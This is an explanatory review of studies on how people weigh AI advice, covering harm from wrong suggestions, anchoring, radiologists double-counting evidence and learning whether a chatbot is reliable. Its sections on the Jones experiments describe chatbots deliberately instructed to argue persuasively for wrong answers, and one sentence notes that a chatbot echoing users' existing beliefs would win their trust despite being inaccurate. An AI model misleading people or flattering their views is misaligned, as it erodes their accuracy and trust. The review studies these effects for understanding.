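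The effect also varied widely between tasks. On FACTS, a set of 300 questions that require looking up facts, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Without FACTS, overall accuracy with candidate answers would have risen by about one point. The assistant couldn't search the web, but people working alone may have done so, since the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. Part of the loss may therefore come from people accepting the assistant's answer instead of looking it up. On Diff-Aware, a set of questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points, although only 13 people had answered those questions alone.

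When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people seldom chose the right one. Among those who chose a listed answer, 11% picked the right one on questions about lying models and 16% on questions about which reply a person would prefer. Listing alternatives therefore gave little protection, even though nothing on the screen marked Sonnet's preferred answer.

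Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. They also sorted questions by whether the model answered correctly when tested separately, which did not always match whether the advice people saw was correct. On FACTS, the separately tested model could search the web, but the assistant could not.

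Small differences in procedure could also have reversed some results. The unassisted answers on FACTS initially combined about seven people's votes per question, compared with about three for the assisted answers. Larger groups vote more accurately, so assistance looked worse than it was until the researchers removed the extra votes. On another task, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, and this accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit there. The overall changes of −0.8 and +2.0 points are too small to support firm conclusions in a study with these problems. The drop of about 15 points on questions the model got wrong is harder to attribute to them, particularly because it appeared with both kinds of assistance.

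#### A study without harm on wrong items

An earlier study by an overlapping group found that accuracy rose instead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation, but only for the questions on which the model was least confident. On the 122 test questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

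These percentages are based on few questions. The model was right on 46 of the 122 and wrong on 76, so the two increases amount to eight and four questions respectively. The four extra correct answers after wrong advice are evidence that such advice doesn't always lower accuracy, but they don't show that it is harmless.

The choice of questions may explain the difference from the later study. People working alone got fewer than three in ten of these questions right, so bad advice could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. A model's second choice is also more likely to be right when its confidence is low. Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as a sign of overreliance, and describe participants who used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions. Overreliance may have kept the gains small, but it didn't push the group below its unaided accuracy.

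### Do better models make harm rarer?

Wrong advice can reduce overall accuracy by at most the share of decisions on which the AI is wrong and the person would have been right alone. That share was 8.9% of all questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, and 12.7% for Sonnet in the study by Shi and colleagues. If an AI errs on 2% of decisions, its errors can lower its users' accuracy by at most two percentage points, even if they accept every one. If it doesn't make them less accurate on the other 98%, it can lower their overall accuracy only if it helps them very little there, which is likely only if they were already right nearly every time.

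As models improve, their remaining errors may become harder to spot. This is usually less harmful to accuracy than it sounds, because someone who can't recognise a wrong answer would often have been wrong without it. An error lowers accuracy only on a question that the person would have got right alone, and even the best models still make some errors of this kind.

#### Errors on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Nearly three quarters of all the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, where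 more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

The lower figure doesn't mean that the best models are wrong 14% of the time. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The single-try figure is the relevant one for average accuracy. The lower figure matters to someone who checks a model once, sees a correct answer and assumes that it can handle every similar question.

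An adviser that is right 97% of the time can still do net harm on easy questions. Suppose a person looking at a photograph would answer an easy question about it correctly 99% of the time without advice. At the acceptance rates in the data of Berger and colleagues, the adviser would need to be right slightly more than 98% of the time to avoid lowering that person's accuracy. An adviser that is right 97% of the time would lower it by about a quarter of a percentage point, or by two points if the person stopped looking at the photograph and copied the answer. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one model had already failed, so models should err less often on easy questions in general than on these.

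#### Does a better AI make people less watchful?

Campagner and colleagues think that a strong AI can stop people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". Their evidence is the four medical data sets in which clinicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. In all four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians had been without it.

Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four data sets fell short of the AI mainly because they ignored good advice. They rejected between 59% and 84% of the AI's correct answers that contradicted a wrong diagnosis of their own, but accepted only 9% to 15% of the wrong answers that contradicted a correct one. The highest rates of giving up a correct diagnosis for a wrong answer, 22% and 36%, came from two data sets in which the AI was less accurate than the clinicians. Since the data sets involved different clinicians and tasks,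 they can't show how the same people would respond to a better AI.

#### Can a stronger model be a riskier partner?

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate, but the proof applies to a narrow case, and the people in the paper's data gained more from the stronger model. A Russian news report on the paper, Antipov's *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ* (December 2026), summarized the result more broadly, saying that the smarter an AI is, the more dangerous it may be to work with.

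The proof concerns correlation neglect, the double counting of evidence that the person and the AI share. In the model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and capability measures how informative each party's evidence is. If someone ignores the overlap and otherwise trusts the AI fully, advice lowers their accuracy when λ is above one half and

AI's capability < (2λ − 1) × person's capability

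Since λ can't be more than 1, the AI must be less capable than the person for its advice to lower the person's accuracy overall. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and already has 90% of the AI's evidence. As the AI's own accuracy rises from 50%, or chance, to about 65%, the person's accuracy with advice falls from 76% to about 75%, a loss of less than one percentage point. This happens because most of the evidence the AI adds is evidence the person counts twice. Beyond that point, the benefit of the new evidence grows faster than the harm from double counting, so the person's accuracy starts to recover. It is back at 76% once the AI is right about 74% of the time, and any further improvement in the AI makes the advice a net benefit.

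To test the model, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning before and after consulting an AI. In the part of the data they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. People who worked with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two AIs, improved by about eight points more than those with Llama 3.1 8B.

These people were also far from the conditions under which the proof predicts harm. They gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before advice could lower accuracy, and the researchers estimated it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. People treated the two models much the same, so the stronger one doesn't seem to have made them less watchful. The stronger model alone was right on 88.4% of the questions, while people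 using it reached 85.1%. They lost more accuracy by doubting its correct answers than by believing its wrong ones.

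## How much weight do people give to AI advice?

When people estimate a number and then see someone else's estimate, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it. Harvey and Fischer (1997) and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) observed this with human advisers, and Bonaccio and Dalal describe many similar results in their 2006 review. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, calls this underweighting the most stable finding in research on advice. The same people can give too little weight to good advice and too much to bad, so the finding doesn't contradict experiments in which people copy a chatbot's wrong answers.

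### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people give advice too little weight because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 coins may remember counting one layer and multiplying by the number of layers. The adviser's 160 comes without reasons, so it looks less well supported, even if the adviser counted more carefully. Another explanation is that people overrate their own ability, and someone who wrongly believes they are the better judge will underweight the advice.

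The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments by Joshua Zonca and colleagues with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and one had a similar profile. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were, which suggests that overrating their own ability is not the only reason people underweight advice. The university compares this behaviour to admitting that an expert knows more on average, but not that the expert knows more in this particular case.

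The result fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation fairly well, because people who know an adviser's general record still don't know the adviser's reasons on the question at hand. But overconfidence could also explain the result, since people could accept the record and still feel they know better each time.

### Too little for good advice, too much for bad

Zonca's participants responded to the quality of their advisers, but not enough. As an extreme case, suppose someone gives every adviser a weight of one third, however accurate the adviser is, and that the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and unbiased.

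| Adviser's typical error, compared with one's own | Best weight | Change in squared error at the best weight | Change at a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | −80% | −53% |
| Equal | 0.50 | −50% | −44% |
| 2 times | 0.20 | −20% | −11% |
| 3 times | 0.10 | −10% | +44% |

People who move a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate get most of the available benefit when the adviser is as accurate as they are. They miss much more of the benefit when the adviser is excellent, and the advice does more harm than good once the adviser's typical error is more than about 2.2 times their own. Zonca and colleagues also found that participants with the best advisers fell especially far short of the best possible performance.

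People make both mistakes in yes-or-no decisions too. In data pooled by Berger and colleagues, they rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them but accepted a fifth of the wrong advice. Whether a study emphasises underreliance or overreliance therefore depends partly on how good its adviser was. Experimenters will mostly see people ignoring good advice if they test only an excellent AI, and accepting bad advice if they plant errors.

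### Moving towards useless advice

People may be unable to ignore advice completely, even when they know it is worthless. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017, *On the inability to ignore useless advice*) told participants that some advice was useless, but participants still moved their estimates towards it.

The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes a famous demonstration from 1974, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 answered 25%, and people who saw 65 answered 45%. The 55-point gap between two meaningless numbers produced a gap of 20 points between the answers,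 or 36% of the original gap. People typically move about a third of the way towards real advice, which is a similar proportion, although the tasks differ. People in advice experiments have already committed to their own estimate, which may also act as an anchor and help explain why they underweight good advice.

Schultze and colleagues found that the movement remained when they controlled statistically for how much participants intended to use the advice. This counts against the simpler explanation that participants doubted the researchers, suspected that the advice might be worth something after all, and used it on purpose. The anchoring part of the movement was also the same whatever the quality of the advice, which anchoring predicts but deliberate use does not. Controlling for intentions relies on people knowing and reporting them accurately, so some deliberate use may have gone undetected.

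On this account, the weight people give to advice has a deliberate part, which rises with the adviser's apparent quality, and an unintended part, which doesn't fall to zero even for bad advisers. When an adviser's errors are very large, the advice starts to do harm at a weight close to zero, so even a small unintended weight matters.

#### When following advice isn't anchoring

Anchoring is a poor explanation for why people follow advice when they have good reason to believe the adviser. Collins makes this point about two experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was. In the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions in the main test, which cut its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had 25 seconds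 per question disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers who had less time, which the researchers interpreted as weaker anchoring.

Collins replies that the workers were following an adviser that the experimenters had vouched for and that had performed well in practice. We also can't tell from workers' disagreement with the AI whether they start from its answer and adjust too little or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. In the second experiment, the AI was about 60% accurate. Workers with the AI did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong and much better when it was right, and overall it made little difference. This comparison shows that the AI's wrong answers hurt performance, but it doesn't show that the workers were irrational.

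This objection is much weaker against the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, because nobody had given those participants a reason to trust the advice. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that anchoring can move people towards bad advice, but that people probably follow a confident, usually accurate AI mainly because they trust it.

### Do people discount AI more than human advice?

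Findings on people's attitudes to algorithms seem to conflict. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

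These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people who had seen errors to choose whose forecasts to use, while Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice, usually without having seen the algorithm err. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) review this research and cite evidence that aversion is also stronger for subjective tasks than for objective ones.

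#### Preferring a human but listening to the machine

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes measured which advisors people preferred and how much weight they gave the advice. Antipov reports that their paper, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026, covers three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake. After receiving a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, they could change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice changed their investments about as much as human advice did.

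*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster on the project, reports two experiments of this kind. In one, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the other, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight of advice in the smaller experiment was 0.43, somewhat above the classic figure of one third. People slightly preferred human advisers on average, scoring 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Those with a strong preference took more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred.

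That last result qualifies Antipov's conclusion that disliking AI doesn't protect people from its influence. Only a strong preference for humans, not a mild one, made a visible difference. In one of the three experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less.

Musso and Kappes didn't examine whether the recommendations were good, so the equal weights could have been too high, too low or right. University of Bayreuth researchers (2026) controlled the quality of the advice in an experiment. Participants chose between two investment providers, one of which was always cheaper for the amount invested. Some decided alone, and others received either a correct or a biased recommendation from a human adviser, an AI chatbot or a chatbot affiliated with a bank. The AI helped people only when its advice was correct.

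People may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, found that involving a human made AI advice more appealing. This was largely because people responded to the human's presence, not because they believed the human improved the advice.

Some evidence suggests that people treat AI and human advice differently. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong advantage for human advice in decisions. If many of the studies it covered asked people how willing they would be to follow advice, the result may reflect their preferences more than the weight they give to advice they actually receive.

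#### Control increases use, whatever the quality

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can alter its answers. Collins reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some participants who chose to use a statistical model could adjust its forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the model alone. Those who could change 10 forecasts made them less accurate. Letting people make changes still raised overall performance, because more of them then chose to use the model.

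Fu and Hanaki cite work by Tse and colleagues (2024) in which giving people more control over the final decision led them to rely too much on an algorithm even when it performed badly. Having control seems to make people more comfortable with an algorithm but no better at judging how good it is.

### Beliefs about what AI can do

General trust in AI didn't predict how much weight people gave to advice in the investment experiment, but beliefs about AI mattered in two studies of fake content. In the experiments by Fu and Hanaki, students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated how much of each article humans had written. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT (GPT-4) or from other students and could revise their own. They gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to other students' estimates, and more weight to sources they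 personally trusted.

Relying on ChatGPT was sensible here because its estimates were better than the students' and improved their accuracy. People are poor at this kind of task. In a meta-analysis that Fu and Hanaki cite, average human accuracy at detecting AI-generated text was 52%, barely better than chance. In a further experiment, participants also gave more weight to linguists than to fellow students. Whether they relied more on linguists or on ChatGPT depended on which wave of the experiment the researchers compared, perhaps because beliefs about AI were changing.

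Fu and Hanaki also looked separately at whether students moved toward the advice and how far they moved. Students were more likely to move when the advice was further from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller share of the distance. People therefore give proportionally less weight to a wildly wrong number, but also to a correct one when their own estimate is far off.

The second study used an adviser that was wrong half the time, no better than chance. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or made by AI. Beside each face, the researchers showed a verdict that they attributed either to 100 human experts or to an algorithm. Among people who thought the verdicts came from AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Attitudes to AI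 made no such difference among people who thought the verdicts came from humans.

The difference between the groups suggests that enthusiasts for AI relied more on the supposed algorithm and were less accurate as a result. If they were simply worse at recognising faces, they should have done worse in both groups. But participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after the task, so their experience with the verdicts could have affected their answers. The university also doesn't mention a group that judged the faces without any verdicts, so the study can't show how much accuracy anyone lost.

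Attitudes may matter here but not in the investment experiment because believing that an AI is good at a particular task is different from trusting AI in general. Someone who worries about AI companies and job losses may still think that an algorithm can spot a fake face or compare two investments. But neither study of fake content manipulated beliefs, so people who believed in AI may have differed from the others in other relevant ways.

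### Counting the same evidence twice

An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how experts can give an AI's advice too little weight and still let it mislead them. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each patient, they gave a probability that a condition was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two conditions: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

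The radiologists always had the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most radiologists read different cases in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so that the researchers could compare a radiologist's judgement of the same case with and without AI. A final 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it.

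Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists. The main results also held under other versions of this standard.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve significantly. Access to the clinical history, which the AI had never seen, reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so each had useful information the other lacked.

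#### When access to the AI lowered accuracy

Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Access to the AI improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and lowered it when the AI gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened both the probability estimates and the follow-up decisions of those who were already confident that the condition was absent.

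Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that expresses beliefs as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form,

belief with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × belief without AI

For an ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and "evidence from the AI" means only what the AI adds to what the person already knows. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. This alone can't make decisions worse. The person moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, they switch to the one an ideal reasoner would make.

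Harm becomes possible when people also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose one patient in ten has a lung condition. A radiologist notices a faint, suspicious shadow on a patient's X-ray, but the clinical history points the other way, so the radiologist puts the probability at 10%. The AI uses the same shadow but not the history, and predicts 40%. If the AI uses no other evidence, its prediction adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 10%.

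A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will count the shadow twice. The AI's 40% implies odds six times those of the one-in-ten base rate, and multiplying the radiologist's own odds by six gives a probability of 40%. A sceptical radiologist who gives the AI only half weight (b = 0.5) will still raise the estimate to about 21%. If a probability above 20% calls for follow-up, this patient will get an unnecessary test, even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

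In this invented case, the radiologist was fairly sure that the condition was absent and the AI was uncertain, and both features accompanied harm in the experiment. The radiologists' assessments in the experiment also drew on some of the same evidence as the AI's predictions. Even among patients with the same true diagnosis, radiologists who couldn't see the AI's predictions gave higher probabilities when those predictions were higher. Of the models the researchers tested, the best fit came from one in which radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and overlooked this overlap.

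Ignorance about the AI probably wasn't the main reason the radiologists underweighted it. They had read how its record compared with other radiologists', seen its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. They also knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but someone can know this without knowing how much of its prediction depends on a shadow they have already considered. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

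In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, researcher Alex Moehring concludes that developers may help a radiologist more with a slightly less accurate AI if its training relies on information the radiologist hasn't already used.

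## Can people learn that an adviser is unreliable?

The radiologists in that experiment had read about the AI's record before they began, but most people who consult a chatbot have to judge its reliability from their own experience. They can do this roughly if they soon find out whether its answers were right. Otherwise, they may keep following an adviser that has been wrong every time.

### Five conversations with a chatbot

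The most direct evidence comes from the four experiments by Jones and colleagues. Their questions had two possible answers and were so hard that students got about half of them right, as they would by guessing. One asked whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it into the pool. (It falls.)

Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The instructions warned them that the chatbot might be wrong. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against the participant's answer, and the share of people who gave in was the measure of how much they still trusted it.

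In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who took the advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the fourth, participants were confident but only half of them were right.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by helpful chatbot | Persuaded by mixed chatbot | Persuaded by unhelpful chatbot |
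|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure (128) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident and right (106) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: confident and right (97) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: confident, half of them right (140) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. With feedback, the share of people persuaded was 46 percentage points higher for the helpful chatbot than for the unhelpful one, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Without feedback, the share was ten points higher for the unhelpful chatbot, but with groups of about 50, that gap could easily be due to chance. The groups are also too small to rule out that a good record helps a little without feedback, perhaps by as much as ten points.

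Even with feedback, people learned imperfectly. In the first experiment, 61% gave in to a chatbot they had just seen fail four times in a row, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. Trusting a chatbot with a good record was reasonable, but feedback about that record also made people more likely to follow its next error. In the third experiment, 67% of those who had seen the helpful chatbot proved right four times then gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had used the same chatbot without feedback.

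### Trust that starts high

In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to it once it had proved reliable. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which is not a significant rise. Errors had a larger effect. In the first experiment, the unhelpful chatbot's success rate in disagreements fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the success rate did not change steadily in any group. In the third, the helpful chatbot's success rate without feedback rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations, but the 100% comes from only 18 disagreements.

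A good record may still add to the chatbot's success. The chatbot argued for the truth in most of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones, and the truth was easier to defend. When the researchers compared conversations in which it argued for the truth equally often, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%. They made this comparison after seeing the data, and another reasonable version of it gave weaker evidence.

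Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of a human adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. But an adviser's reputation can fall only if people notice the errors and blame the adviser for them.

People without feedback did resist some of the chatbot's false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they sided with it in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful chatbot were no more guarded on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

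Even people who concluded that an adviser was unreliable didn't always act on that conclusion. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the unhelpful chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, although most had just followed its advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to mislead them, but participants thought its errors were about equally likely to be honest mistakes or deliberate deception.

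### Bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, another 217 people had no conversation and saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. The source's record still mattered. With feedback, 25% of people followed the helpful source and 6% followed the unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. So people don't need to build up a relationship with an adviser to learn from its record, and they may learn that it is unreliable much as they would with a faulty instrument.

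The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers, who were other participants told which answer to defend. Over all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Having a perfect record rather than a mixed one raised the chatbot's success rate on the final question from 55% to 90%. The human advisers' rate rose from 45% to 51%, which could be chance.

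This doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a competent person. The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. One explained, for example, that helium "makes it defy gravity". Giving correct answers may have done little for their reputation because their explanations were so poor.

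### How much does it help to argue for the truth?

People could protect themselves without knowing an adviser's track record if false arguments were less convincing than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the chatbot's record couldn't affect the comparison. The chatbot won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. In the break-even formula, acceptance rates like these barely lower the accuracy an adviser needs. Someone who is right half the time alone would still need an adviser that is right about 47% of the time.

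The truth's advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. The estimated advantage was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Hints without an argument gave the truth no advantage, so people seem to need the argument itself to find the flaw in a false claim.

This protection is weakest when people are most likely to want advice. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Participants who said they knew more about the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

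### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

People who never learn the right answers can still notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show when this works. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and they err independently on two-option questions, then

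rate of agreement = ab + (1−a)(1−b)

The first term covers questions that the person and the adviser both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong. Better advisers agree with the person more often if a is above one half, and less often if it is below. If a is exactly one half, every adviser agrees half the time.

Suppose someone is right on 40 of 100 questions and tries three advisers.

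| Adviser's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement with this person | Agreement with someone who is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 12 | 44% | 62% |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 48% | 54% |
| 30% | 12 | 42 | 54% | 42% |

A person who judges advisers by how often they agree with her will prefer the one that is right 60% of the time if she is offered only the first two. Copying its answers would still raise her accuracy from 40% to 60%, though the better adviser would raise it more. If she is offered all three, she will prefer the worst, and copying its answers would cut her accuracy from 40% to 30%. Someone who is right 70% of the time would rank the three correctly by the same method.

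People seldom do worse than guessing on two-option questions unless the questions are misleading, like the canoe question, which only 19% of students in a preliminary test got right. The problem is smaller when there are many possible answers, because two people who are both wrong will usually give different answers unless they are prone to the same mistake.

Jones and colleagues designed their study so that participants could not judge a chatbot's reliability by how often it agreed with them. The first four conversations covered two questions that participants had answered correctly and two that they had answered incorrectly, and every chatbot agreed with them exactly twice. The results therefore show that people learned little from the conversations alone. People who know more about a subject and can notice how often a chatbot agrees with them might do better.

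#### When agreement works and when it misleads

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots, a task set so that they were right about 71% of the time. Over 500 trials, they got advice from four simulated advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even on the half of the participants who received no feedback on individual trials. This shows that people can learn something about advisers without feedback, although with 23 people in each half, the experiment can't rule out that feedback made a difference. Numerical advice may offer further clues, because some answers are obviously wrong. Jones and colleagues recount that Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people for the dates of historical events, a task in which an adviser who dated the American constitution to 1450 would be easy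 to recognize as unreliable.

A second experiment with 46 other people separated agreement from accuracy. Some advisers shared the participant's mistakes, so they agreed often without being accurate. People who got no feedback rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much these people followed the advice. Agreement also swayed people who got feedback, although they could see that it didn't make an adviser more accurate.

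People can judge an adviser better if they give its agreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer, rather than counting every agreement equally. Pescetelli and Yeung found signs of this in a third experiment, where three advisers were equally accurate and agreed equally often overall. Without feedback, people most trusted the adviser that tended to agree when they were confident. With feedback, they trusted that adviser least, since it mostly confirmed what they already knew. The method works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and it was not for the students who were wrong on 45% of their most confident answers. Someone who is right on 55% of such questions would see an 80% accurate adviser agree only two percentage points more often than a 60% accurate one, which is too small a difference to notice in a few conversations.

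This habit also affects which advisers people choose and how much they rely on machines. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two advisers and then chose between them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who knew nothing about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them more often on decisions they felt confident about. A chatbot that adapts its answers to what a user already believes would therefore gain the user's trust even if it were inaccurate.

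### When a good adviser gets worse

An adviser's reliability can also change, for instance after a software update or when a user moves on to harder questions. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort 216 images, either abstract shapes that followed a hidden rule or pictures that might be real or AI-generated. They did this once alone and once, at least a day later, with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first third of the images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and returned to 90% for the last third.

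Participants rated their trust at intervals. Their trust had hardly changed after the drop to 75%, but by the next rating, after the drops to 60% and 45%, it had fallen and distrust had risen. Neither recovered once the advice was good again. People therefore noticed a large decline but not a moderate one, or at least not straight away.

Their behaviour changed less than their ratings. With advice, they were correct roughly 84% of the time before the adviser's decline, 75% during it and 84% afterwards (converted from the study's d′ scores). Their steady reliance helped them in the last third because the adviser had recovered, and they would have lost most of the advice's benefit then if they had started ignoring it. If the adviser had stayed bad, relying on it would have kept reducing their accuracy.

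Even during the decline, when the advice was right only about 60% of the time, people did no worse than the roughly 68% they had managed alone. This gives no sign of net harm, but people had also had more practice by then, which could have hidden some harm.

### Which decisions give feedback?

Some everyday advice is easy to check. A driver soon learns whether the suggested road was closed, and a programmer can run the code a chatbot has written. In such cases people can learn from feedback, as participants did in the experiments that provided it. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, rejected more wrong answers when they had both feedback and a reward.

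Jones and colleagues point out that much other advice offers no such check. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a badly written letter. Disputes about history, politics or a friend's motives may never be settled. Feedback can also be one-sided. If a doctor follows an AI's advice to order a biopsy, the laboratory will show whether the suspicion was right, but if the doctor follows its advice to send the patient home, a missed cancer may be found much later at another hospital.

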